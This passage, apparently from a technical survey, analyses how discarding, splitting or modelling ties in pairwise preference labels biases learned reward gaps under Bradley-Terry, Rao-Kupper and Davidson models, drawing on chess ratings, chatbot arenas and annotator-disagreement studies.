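Even without quality labels, the model generally scored 100 hand-picked good answers above 5 and 100 bad ones below 5. Comparisons alone cannot set that threshold, so the language model probably drew on what it already knew about scores out of ten. But this was an easy test, because the answers were clearly good or clearly bad.

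The final score is the average of the nine grades, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most likely grade instead cut accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced too many ties. But a weighted average almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so a developer who wants to recognise ties has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

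## Does discarding ties bias the learned reward?

Discarding ties can widen the learned reward gap between two answers, narrow it, or leave it exactly right. The effect depends on whether the developer dropped the ties or turned them into wins and losses, and on why the judges declared them.

Suppose a very large number of judges compare the same two answers. Call the shares of wins, ties and losses for the first answer w, t and l. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair sets Δ to the logarithm of the odds in its training data, so

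dropping ties gives: fitted Δ = log(w / l)

splitting ties gives: fitted Δ = log((w + t/2) / (l + t/2)).

A tie can be split by choosing the winner with a coin flip or by giving each answer half a win. The labels are the same on average, but coin flips add noise. If two equally good answers tie half the time, coin-flip labels have twice the variance of half-win labels, so a developer needs twice as many for the same precision.

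Whatever the judges are like, splitting ties gives a smaller gap than dropping them, because adding the same number to both sides of a ratio pulls it towards one. Which gap is closer to the truth depends on the model the judges follow.

### A true gap of 1

Suppose a pair has a true Δ of 1 and equal answers tie half the time, so that ν is 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson.

| True model | Win / tie / loss | Wins after dropping | Fitted Δ | Wins after splitting | Fitted Δ |
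|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 81.3% | 1.47 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 62.2% | 0.50 |

Under Davidson's model, w/l is e^Δ by construction, so dropping ties returns the true Δ for any value of ν. Splitting them gives

fitted Δ = Δ/2 + log[(e^(Δ/2) + ν) / (1 + νe^(Δ/2))].

When ν is 1, the logarithm is zero and the fitted gap is exactly half the true one. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* explains that Davidson's own estimates also depend on each item's wins plus half its ties. But for this pair, the better answer's expected score is 62.2% under Davidson's model and 73.1% under Bradley-Terry, so fitting Bradley-Terry to a score of 62.2% gives a smaller gap.

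Under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties gives

fitted Δ = Δ + log[(1 + νe^Δ) / (e^Δ + ν)].

The added term has the same sign as Δ, so every gap grows. If judges had no threshold, the better answer would win 73.1% of the comparisons and lose 26.9%. The threshold turns about 35% of those wins and 59% of the losses into ties, because a judge needs a larger error to name the worse answer. The remaining comparisons therefore overstate the better answer's advantage. In Davidson's model, ties replace 47% of the wins and 47% of the losses, so discarding them doesn't change the odds.

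Dropping ties is harmless under a wider class of models than Davidson's. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model how two items differ and analyse its answer in two stages. The first stage is the probability that the language model mentions a feature. If it does, the probability that it favours a given item is a logistic function of the score difference, adjusted for the order of presentation. When verdicts have this structure, a developer can drop ties without biasing Δ. The chance of a tie can depend on the prompt, the judge or the quality of the answers, as long as the odds among decisive verdicts stay at e^Δ.

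For close pairs, the fitted Δ is the true Δ multiplied by the factor in the table, where T is the probability that two equal answers tie.

| True model | Ties dropped | Ties split |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 1 + T | 1 − T² |
| Davidson | 1 | 1 − T |

In the typewriter-ribbon data, where the tie rate T was about 18%, dropping ties would widen small gaps by 18% under the Rao-Kupper model, while splitting them would narrow those gaps by only 3%. Under the Davidson model, splitting ties would narrow those gaps by 18%.

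For larger gaps, the errors under Rao-Kupper level off. With ν at 3, a true gap of 3 becomes 3.98 if ties are dropped and 2.54 if they are split. Dropping ties adds at most log ν, which is 1.10 here. Under Davidson's model, the error from splitting has no such limit. With ν at 1, splitting reduces a gap of 3 to 1.5.

A third way to handle ties is to count each one as a full win for both sides, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists among the standard options. This narrows the gap even more than splitting ties does. In the worked case, it gives 0.53 under Rao-Kupper and 0.34 under Davidson.

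Filters like Meta's, which remove slight preferences as well as ties, act like a wider threshold. In the earlier graded example, with thresholds at ±0.4, ±1.2 and ±2.5 and a true Δ of 0.8, dropping only the ties gives a fitted Δ of 0.95, and dropping "slightly better" as well raises it to 1.21. Keeping only clear preferences gives cleaner labels, but the plain Bradley-Terry loss then overestimates the reward gaps.

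### The theorem on coin-flipped ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu proved the best-known result on this question. They assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and break ties by a fair coin flip. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those forced choices then learns

fitted Δ = Δ + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ))].

The proof has three steps:

1. The best Bradley-Terry fit matches the observed win rates, so σ(fitted Δ) = w + t/2 and σ(−fitted Δ) = l + t/2.
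2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the ties: σ(fitted Δ) − σ(−fitted Δ) = w − l.
3. Substituting the Rao-Kupper formulas for w and l and solving for the fitted Δ gives the result.

The logarithm has the opposite sign to Δ, so the bias shrinks every gap. Its size never exceeds

log((1 + ν²) / (2ν)),

which is 0.22 when ν is 2, 0.51 when ν is 3, and 0.96 when ν is 5.

The theorem is about ties that judges broke at random, although the abstract attributes the bias to "disregarding ties", which could easily be taken to mean dropping them. Under the same Rao-Kupper model, dropping the ties produces a bias in the opposite direction, from 1 to 1.47 rather than to 0.77. The theorem therefore applies to datasets collected without a tie button, such as Anthropic's, but not to those whose developers filtered out ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

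The coin-flip assumption also fits the model poorly. A Rao-Kupper judge without a tie button could follow the faint impression that fell short of the threshold. The first answer would then win whenever Δ plus the judge's random error is above zero, which happens with probability σ(Δ). This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the bias disappears. In the worked case, judges who followed their impressions would break 62% of the ties in favour of the better answer, compared with 50% for judges who flipped coins. The dot-counting experiment suggested about 65% for its unsure workers, although that task had a right answer and differed in difficulty. Real forced choices probably lie between the two extremes, which would make the theorem's bias an upper estimate.

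The theorem also treats each pair separately, while a reward model has to give every answer a single reward. With ν at 3 and three answers spaced one unit apart, the formula requires gaps of 0.77 between neighbours and 1.61 between the top and bottom answers. No three rewards can satisfy this, because the two smaller gaps add up to 1.54. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts neighbours about 0.79 apart. The difference from the formula is small here, so the formula remains a good guide.

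To measure the bias directly, Liu, Ge and Zhu generated a random reward function and simulated verdicts from it with the Rao-Kupper model. They trained the same network once with the tie-aware loss and once with the Bradley-Terry loss on coin-flipped ties. The Bradley-Terry network's average error in the reward gaps exceeded the tie-aware network's by 0.021 when ν was 2, 0.024 when it was 5, and 0.035 when it was 10. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the paper does not give the typical size of the true gaps, so it is hard to tell whether these differences are large.

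### Correcting the bias

Under the formula, each fitted Δ corresponds to exactly one true Δ, so a developer who knows ν can correct the bias after training. For example, when ν is 3, a fitted gap of 0.77 corresponds to a true gap of 1.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the bias during training instead. At each step, their algorithm treats the network's current gap as the biased one, solves the formula for the true gap, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. As described, this seems to move the network's gap in the wrong direction. Training adjusts the network until the converted gap matches the labels. In the worked case the labels correspond to 0.77, so the converted gap settles at 0.77 and the network's own gap at 0.58, which is further from the true gap of 1 than the uncorrected 0.77. Removing the bias would require treating the network's gap as the true one, adding the bias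 to it, and comparing the result with the labels. The accuracy gains that Liu, Ge and Zhu report therefore probably have some other cause.

Dropped ties need a different correction. If O is the odds of a win to a loss after dropping, then under Rao-Kupper

e^Δ = [(O − 1) + √((O − 1)² + 4ν²O)] / (2ν).

In the worked case O is 4.35, and the formula gives Δ = 1. Applying the coin-flip correction to this filtered data would instead raise the estimate from 1.47 to 1.84, further from 1. A developer therefore has to know how the ties were removed before correcting for their absence. If Davidson's model is right, dropped ties need no correction.

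### A different target

Liu, Pan and colleagues start from the wisdom-of-the-crowd premise that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If the reward model should learn that share, half-win labels are unbiased.

The two papers are mathematically consistent. In the Rao-Kupper example, the average label is 0.683, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.77. Liu, Ge and Zhu call this wrong because the judges' underlying reward difference is 1. If the target is a population preference of 68.3%, 0.77 is correct, and a reward model that returned 1 would overstate the preference.

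Chess statisticians have made the same choice. Joe (1990), in *Extended Use of Paired Comparison Models, with Application to Chess Rankings*, defines strength so that the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw depends on the difference between the two players' strengths. If that relationship is logistic, counting each draw as half a win gives correct estimates of strength, however often the players draw.

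Part of the disagreement is factual. If the population share means the share of people who would pick a response when forced to choose, then counting a tie as half a win for each response is right only if ties would split evenly under forced choice. A developer can check this by giving some judges a tie button and others none.

Whether discarding ties biases the reward also depends on what the reward should measure. Suppose 10% of people prefer the first answer, none prefer the second, and 90% value them equally. Counting each tie as half a win gives an average label of 0.55 and a Δ of 0.20. Dropping the ties leaves a unanimous vote and an infinite Δ. Half-wins give the more sensible number here, but they would give the same number if 55% of people strongly preferred the first answer and 45% strongly preferred the second. A developer who cares about how much people gain from a better answer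 would want to tell these cases apart, but neither treatment measures the size of that gain.

### When the scale doesn't matter

These biases change the size of the reward gap between two answers, but not which answer has the higher reward. The gap Δ affects the policy through the ratio Δ/β, so if every gap shrinks by half, a developer who also halves β gets the same ideal policy.

For example, with β at 0.1 and a true Δ of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^10, or about 22,000. Under Davidson with ν at 1, half-win labels reduce this factor to e^5, or about 148. Setting β to 0.05 restores the original factor. Developers usually choose β by trying several values and comparing the results, so they would make much of this adjustment without knowing about the bias. The same applies to DPO, which has the same ideal policy.

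The bias under Rao-Kupper is fairly close to a constant factor. With ν at 3, dropping ties multiplies very small reward gaps by 1.50, a gap of 1 by 1.47 and a gap of 3 by 1.33. Multiplying β by 1.4 would leave each of these within about 7% of the right value. Splitting ties multiplies the same gaps by 0.75, 0.77 and 0.85.

Football results suggest that a wrong scale can matter little. Szczecinski and Djebbi rated English Premier League teams with ordinary Elo, which counts a draw as half a win, and with their κ-Elo, then predicted games in the second half of each season. Ordinary Elo did badly when they used its implied draw rate of 50%. When they kept the same ratings but used a lower draw rate, its average log-loss was within 0.02 of κ-Elo's in each of the five seasons from 2009 to 2014. This agrees with *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, which accepts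 half-wins for estimating strengths but not for estimating probabilities.

*RENEW* also found only small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5. But its simulated judge made no errors and declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally accurate, so neither treatment had much chance to introduce bias.

### Tie rates that vary between prompts

A single β can correct a single scale factor. If the tie rate varies between prompts, the factor varies too. Suppose the fitted gaps for a prompt are c times the true ones. Training the policy on that prompt then maximises

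c × (average true reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

which has the same solution as

average true reward − (β/c) × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The effective penalty is β/c, so the policy moves further from the reference model on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to quality.

Suppose equally good answers tie 10% of the time on programming questions and 60% on requests for poems. For both kinds of prompt, the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the true Δ between them is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy should write the better answer 88% of the time. The table shows how often a policy trained on each kind of data would do so.

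| True model and treatment | Programming | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ties dropped | 88% | 88% |
| Davidson, ties split | 86% | 69% |
| Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | 90% | 96% |
| Rao-Kupper, ties split | 88% | 78% |

Splitting ties makes the policy too cautious about poems under both models, while dropping them makes it too aggressive under Rao-Kupper. No single β fixes either problem. Lowering β to correct the caution about poems would make the policy too aggressive about programs. Because one network learns both tasks, the prompts with inflated gaps would also have more influence on its training.

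Chess has a version of this problem. Glickman warns that ignoring ties is most harmful when they are frequent and non-random, and told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that counting draws as half-wins may produce "stagnant ratings", especially for elite players. Glickman's fitted draw rates are 24% for two players rated 1500 and 34% for two rated 2200. At those rates, counting draws as half-wins under Davidson's model would shrink a small skill gap to 76% of its true size between the weaker players and 66% between the stronger ones. The same gap would look about 13% smaller at the higher level. Dropping the draws would avoid this, because Glickman's extension leaves the odds of a win to a loss unchanged.

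Liu, Pan and colleagues' premise implies instead that if most people see no difference between the two poems, the population's preference really is weaker, and a policy that changes less is responding correctly. The smaller gap is a mistake only if the people who declared ties cared about the difference as much as those who named a winner, and the tie rate alone cannot show whether they did.

A developer who has kept the ties can let ν depend on the prompt, as Frick and colleagues did for chatbot scores. A developer who has discarded the ties but knows how many there were on each kind of prompt can often estimate the correction from those counts. Without the ties or the counts, the developer cannot tell whether a large gap is real or was inflated by discarding ties.

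### The cost of a smaller sample

Even when dropping ties causes no bias, it leaves fewer labels. If 30 to 40% of comparisons are ties, as in the arena datasets, the simplest calculation gives standard errors 20 to 29% larger than if every comparison had a winner. A tie-aware model trained on all the labels is a fairer comparison, because a developer cannot turn ties into genuine wins.

*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) derives formulas for the precision of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which can be used to calculate how much of the information about Δ remains after ties are dropped. The table uses a ν of 1 for Davidson and 3 for Rao-Kupper, and assumes the developer corrects for the threshold in the Rao-Kupper case.

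| True Δ | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | 43% | 18% |

Dropping ties loses no information about the gap Δ when the answers are equal. The tie rate peaks there, so a small change in Δ hardly affects it, and the number of ties is almost no help in telling which answer is slightly ahead. At a Δ of 3, the worse answer wins only 2 or 3% of comparisons, so estimating the odds from decisive pairs alone takes a very large sample. Ties are still common enough at that point to show that the gap is not even larger. Under Rao-Kupper, a developer who drops ties at this gap would need between five and six times as many comparisons to match the precision of the full data.

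These figures assume that ν is known, as do the formulas of Han and colleagues. If a developer estimated a separate ν for every pair, ties would add nothing to Davidson's estimate of Δ. Keeping ties helps because many pairs share the same ν, and the benefit disappears if ν varies in ways the model doesn't capture.

Half-win labels make the estimate less noisy but biased, the reverse of dropping ties. Under the Davidson model with ν = 1 and a true Δ of 1, a large-sample approximation gives the half-win estimate a lower mean squared error until the pair has about 30 judgments. After that, dropping ties does better. Doubling the half-win estimate removes the bias and gives the same result as the full Davidson model, but only when equal answers tie half the time.

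Dropping ties also removes more data from some prompts than from others. If programming and poetry prompts each started with 100 close pairs, about 90 programming pairs would remain but only 40 poetry pairs. The standard error for poetry would then be 1.5 times that for programming, even under Davidson's model, where neither estimate is biased.

### Telling the two models apart

Discarding ties does not bias the learned reward if the judges follow the Davidson model, but it does if they follow Rao-Kupper. It is rarely possible to tell from the remaining comparisons which model describes the judges. If no two pairs share a response, Bradley-Terry can match any odds exactly, so an inflated reward gap fits as well as a true one.

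Labels with ties allow a direct test. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the Rao-Kupper tie probability is a constant times the product of the win and loss probabilities:

Rao-Kupper: t = (ν² − 1) × w × l

Davidson: t = 2ν × √(w × l).

A developer could test which model fits better, without estimating any rewards, by collecting many judgments on each of several pairs and plotting the logarithm of t against the logarithm of w × l. The points should follow a line with a slope of 1 under the Rao-Kupper model and one half under the Davidson model.

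The test needs pairs in which one answer is much better than the other, because the models agree when answers are equal. Suppose equal answers tie half the time, and another pair has win-to-loss odds of 20 to 1. Davidson predicts ties in 30% of comparisons for that pair, and Rao-Kupper predicts 22%. Even if the odds were known exactly, a researcher would need about 250 judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two models. All the answers should also come from the same prompt, or from prompts with similar tie rates, since differences in ν between pairs could produce almost any slope.

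A second group of judges with no tie button would show how people break ties. In the worked Rao-Kupper case, the better answer would win 73.1% of forced choices if judges broke ties by following their faint impressions, and 68.3% if they broke them at random. Telling these two rates apart would take about 700 judgments, even if the figures from the group with the button were exact.

The existing evidence does not consistently favour either model. Joe found that Davidson's model fits chess badly because draw rates vary widely between players. Daniel Shawul wrote on the TalkChess forum that earlier work comparing three draw models had found that Davidson's fitted chess best, but the best of the three could still fit poorly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model fitted contests between machine-learning algorithms significantly worse than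 the simple rules for dropping or splitting ties. Ameli and colleagues found no clear difference between the two models on arena votes, but those votes compare chatbots across many different prompts, and varying tie rates could easily hide a difference.

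## What a tie tells us about the judge, the question and the answers

Every method that trains on ties moves the reward difference Δ towards zero. This is right only if a tie means that the two answers are about equally good, but judges can declare a tie for several other reasons.

| Cause of the tie | Example | True reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Two correct pancake recipes list the ingredients in a different order | None |
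| A difference too small to notice | One of two long essays contains an extra needless word | Tiny |
| An easy question | Both answers name Paris as the capital of France | None or tiny |
| Answers that cannot be compared | A grieving person gets practical steps from one reply and comfort from the other | Perhaps undefined |
| Lack of effort | A judge paid by the pair presses the tie button without reading | Any size |
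| Disagreement | Two judges want a short answer, two want a long one, and the vote is even | Large for each judge, zero on average |

Careless ties distort the estimated gap between two answers most when one is clearly better. Suppose judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, but declare a tie without reading in 10% of cases. A developer who fits the model with the correct ν will estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.87 and a true gap of 3 as 2.40. Dropping ties avoids this error, because careless ties replace the same proportion of wins as of losses.

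Response times might help to identify these ties. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger, though speed also depends on the person and how complex the task is. An honest tie should therefore usually be slow, and one given much faster than the annotator's normal pace is suspicious. But two nearly identical answers would also produce a quick tie.

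### Draws between chatbots

Tang and colleagues tested whether a draw in an arena is evidence that two chatbots are equally good. They replayed the votes from their three datasets in chronological order through four rating systems: Elo, TrueSkill, an online version of Bradley-Terry, and Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They used the current ratings to predict whether each vote would be a win, a loss or a draw, then updated the ratings. In one version of the experiment, they skipped the update after draws.

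Skipping those updates improved the predictions, even though they still had to cover draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. For example, Elo's accuracy on the votes about search agents rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. But the gains were statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases, and leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The team also set the draw margin to suit the version that kept the updates, so the comparison didn't favour ignoring draws.

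Part of the gain from ignoring draws may come from avoiding the bias of half-win labels, which Elo and the online Bradley-Terry system use. TrueSkill doesn't use these labels, and it gained the least.

To find out what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from the text-only dataset from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Their explanation is that almost any chatbot can answer a very easy question, and that two chatbots are more likely to give the same answer to an objective one. Most other scores made no significant difference, although the most subjective questions had fewer draws.

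By contrast, draws were barely related to how close the two ratings were. Across all 106,000 text-only contests, draws were about equally common at every rating gap except in the widest tenth of gaps, where they were 4 to 11% less likely.

Tie-aware likelihoods predict something similar, so this may not be a serious problem for them. In the text-only dataset, the higher-rated chatbot won only about 61% of decisive votes, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.45. If equal chatbots draw 35% of the time, the draw rate at that gap should be 34.4% under Davidson and 33.5% under Rao-Kupper. Most of the chatbots may have been too close in strength for the draw rate to fall noticeably.

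Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena data. Many of the gaps were wide, with the better chatbot winning 82% of those votes in the median pair. Ties were concentrated among the closely matched pairs.

### From chatbots to answers

A reward model scores individual answers, and ties could be strong evidence about two particular answers even if they were no evidence about two chatbots' average skill. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Chatbots X and Y answer the easy ones equally well, but X's answers to the hard ones are better by a Δ of 3. Chatbots Y and Z are equally good on average because each gives the better answer to half of the questions, always by 3. Under the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, equally good answers tie in 50% of comparisons and answers 3 apart tie in 11%.

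X and Y will therefore draw 31% of their contests, and Y and Z only 11%. Most of the draws between X and Y come from questions where the answers really are equal, so the draws are good evidence about the answers. But anyone who took draws as a sign of equal skill would conclude that X and Y are more evenly matched than Y and Z.

Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, but they don't establish it. Voters might also be more willing to vote for a tie on easy questions, even when the gap between the answers is the same. If so, a developer would need a tie parameter that varies with the prompt. Collecting many votes on each pair of answers would help separate the two explanations, but arenas rarely do that.

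A more direct test needs independent evidence of how good each text is. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used 200 school reading passages that teachers had already compared for how easy they are to understand. Language models compared the passages in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order amounts to a tie. The table shows how often the verdict changed among the quarter of pairs closest according to the teachers and the quarter furthest apart.

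| Judge | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% |

All three judges tied more often on close pairs, as tie-aware models assume, but their ties are not equally informative. GPT-5.4-mini was 8.5 times as likely to tie on a close pair as on a distant one, while Gemma-3-4B was only 1.7 times as likely. Whenever Gemma's verdict changed when the order was swapped, it had picked the passage shown first both times, so many of its ties reflect its bias towards the first passage and are weak evidence about the passages themselves. Human judges can be biased too, and some avoid choosing a tie even when they taste identical samples.

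### Chains of ties

Ties become harder to interpret when they form a chain. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that A and C need not be equal just because A ties with B and B ties with C. Economists' theories of preference generally took for granted that they were.

Suzuki (2010) quotes Luce's example in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. The drinker cannot tell any cup from the next and is indifferent between the two, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

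Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. It has a simple numerical form, which Scott and Suppes proved for any finite set of options: a person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where u is the value of an option and δ is a fixed threshold. If neither option beats the other by more than δ, they tie. The Rao-Kupper model has the same threshold but adds random error to each judgment. Luce also proposed a separate theory of probabilistic choice in 1959, and Horan, in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines the two.

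Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever two answers differ in value by at most a threshold δ. If δ is 1 and three answers are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. In general, the two ends of a chain of n ties can differ by as much as nδ, so a developer should not label two answers as tied just because each ties with a third.

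A reward model can learn that the last answer in a chain of ties is better than the first if someone has compared the two directly. Suppose the training data contain one verdict for each pair in the example. If each tie is counted as half a win for each answer, the fitted reward for the third answer is 1.51 higher than for the first, with the second halfway between. The Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 gives a gap of 1.80 between the first and third answers.

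If nobody has compared the first and last answers in the chain, both methods give every answer in it the same reward. In the coffee example, 400 ties between neighbours would produce 401 equal cups. With half-win labels, adding a single verdict for the first cup over the last raises the reward gap between them to about 5.6, spread evenly over the 400 steps. Dropping the ties would leave only that verdict and no comparisons to place the other 399 cups.

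Some ways of collecting data cannot record that a labeller sees a difference between answers A and C but none between A and B or between B and C. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked several answers at once, and in a ranking, if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A also ties with C. A labeller who sees a difference only between A and C must therefore either leave it out or report a difference they don't see between B and one of the others.

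Researchers who evaluate AI judges often count broken chains as mistakes. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes them in its measure of inconsistency, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires a rational judge's preferences to form a ranking in which ties carry over. Brocai and Becker argue that a broken chain can be valid. They tested six judges on the reading passages and a set of student essays, and broken chains made up 3.6% to 29.3% of all triples. They found no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

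A broken chain, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie, can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the judge has a threshold. If three answers are exactly equal and the judge independently ties each pair half the time, 37.5% of triples will have two ties and one winner. Only repeated judgments can show whether the preference between A and C is real.

### Ties that a small improvement doesn't break

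If a person values two answers equally, any noticeable improvement to one should make it the better answer. Philosophers use this test to look for options that cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two do not appear to be equally good.

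The same can happen with answers. Suppose a judge declares a tie between two replies to a grieving person, one practical and one comforting. The developer then corrects a clumsy sentence in the practical reply. The judge agrees that the new version is better than the old one, but still cannot choose between it and the comforting reply.

However, a threshold can produce the same result. Suppose the threshold is again 1, and the practical reply is worth 0, the comforting reply 0.5 and the improved practical reply 1.1. The judge notices the improvement of 1.1, but not the difference of 0.6 between the improved reply and the comforting one. All three replies are still comparable, because their values lie on a single scale.

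Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the argument for incomparability assumes that whatever beats one of two tied options must beat the other. Someone who assumes instead that any two options can be ranked or are equal can conclude from the same test that this rule fails. The test alone gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. Raleigh also describes an experiment by Messerli and Reuter that suggests a significant majority of people would break the rule.

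Improving the practical reply a second time makes the test more useful. Under one of the semiorder axioms Suzuki lists, if w beats x and x beats y, then any fourth option z must either lose to w or beat y. Let y be the original practical reply, x the improved version, w a version with a further noticeable improvement, and z the comforting reply. The comforting reply tied with the original, so under the axiom it must lose to the twice-improved version. If it ties with that version too, a fixed threshold cannot explain the ties.

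The result would still need careful interpretation. People may be better at spotting a difference between two drafts of one reply than between two unlike replies. If so, the threshold isn't fixed. Philosophers also dispute what persistent ties mean. Some think one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other, but that it is vague which. Ruth Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation.

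A reward model cannot represent most of these possibilities, because two rewards are either equal or one is higher. If training gives the practical and comforting replies the same reward, a correction that raises the practical reply's reward by 0.2 puts it ahead. Policy training then favours the practical reply, although the judge would still call the pair a tie. A developer can leave such pairs out, as Christiano and colleagues did, only if judges have a separate button for them, but most interfaces have a single tie button.

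### Split votes

When several people judge the same pair, their votes can tie even if none of them is undecided. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) counts each group's verdict as a tie when that group is split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes the shared indifference of several people choosing "tie" from a split vote, which reflects a real difference between people. In its example, a request for five blue cocktails, one annotator preferred a plain list of recipes and another preferred a version with a chatty introduction.

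Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did the largest study of such splits, *Diverging Preferences*. They called a pair split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split.

The team read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Length was the most common, playing a role in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear prompts played a role in 20% and 22%. For example, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what the server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Errors in the answers accounted for some of the disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to people's individual preferences.

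A Δ of zero is a reasonable average for an evenly split pair, but a developer can't tell from it that a more specific prompt would have settled the choice, which would be useful to know. If the user had said which kind of server impression they wanted, one answer would have been clearly better. Adding such a detail wouldn't separate two answers that everyone values equally.

Ordinary reward models don't give split pairs a Δ near zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings and measured the gap between the two answers' scores. The average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they were split. For pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34. Bradley-Terry models also treated split pairs much like agreed ones, even when the team trained them on each annotator's label separately. Using a small gap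 to detect split pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues instead represent each answer's reward as a normal distribution. The model predicts a tie when rewards drawn for two answers differ by less than 0.5, and a significant preference when they differ by 1.5 or more. Suppose two answers have the same mean reward and their rewards vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will declare a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will, while 24% will significantly prefer one answer and 24% the other.

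When the means are equal, the model predicts that each answer will win half of the forced choices, whatever the standard deviation. Without recorded ties, a dataset therefore cannot show whether people are indifferent or divided.

On MultiPref, the new model picked the preferred answer about as often as Bradley-Terry, 66.4% of the time against 66.3%. It was better at detecting split pairs, scoring 0.615 against 0.458, but was still far from reliable, since guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. An earlier method that ignored ties and the strength of preferences picked the preferred answer only 53.3% of the time. It also ignored any correlation between the two rewards, so the missing ties may not be the main reason for its low accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea of predicting a mean and a spread, using the share of annotators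 who chose each answer as the training label.

Those shares are very uncertain when only a few people vote. If the public is evenly divided, four judges who each name a winner will split two against two 38% of the time. If 70% of the public prefers the first answer, the judges will still split evenly 26% of the time. An even split among four judges is therefore weak evidence that the public is evenly divided. In a study of image labels, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026, *Same Target, Different Basins*) found a partial remedy. Training on individual votes in turn worked better than training on their average when each image had only a few votes, but the two methods worked equally well when there were many.

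AI judges are a poor substitute for a larger panel. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner for 74% of split pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed, but for only 43% of pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Ties from such a judge, like those that Liu, Ge and Zhu used for training, are therefore more likely to reflect shared indifference than disagreement. On HelpSteer2, the gap between split pairs and agreed ties was much smaller (57% and 52%).

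A developer needs several judgments of each pair, recorded separately, to tell indifference from disagreement. *Whose Gold?* describes such datasets as scarce. PRISM, a collection of human preferences, assigned only one participant to each conversation. HelpSteer2 originally came with only averaged scores, and Zhang and colleagues had to arrange the release of its individual annotations before anyone else could study the disagreements.

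## Do reward models and policies improve when trained on ties?

Three research teams have trained language models on tied pairs by building a tie-aware likelihood into DPO, and all three report gains. In the best-designed comparison, tie-aware training matched ordinary DPO in translation and summarisation while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. Many of the other gains are hard to attribute to ties, because a tie-aware loss also changes what a policy learns from decisive pairs. The usual baseline was also ordinary DPO with an arbitrary winner for each tie, whereas most developers would have dropped the ties.

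### How a tie trains a policy

Chen and colleagues built two losses, DPO-RK from the Rao-Kupper model and DPO-D from the Davidson model. Both keep DPO's formula for the reward. Training raises the log-probability of a win on decisive pairs and the log-probability of a tie on tied pairs.

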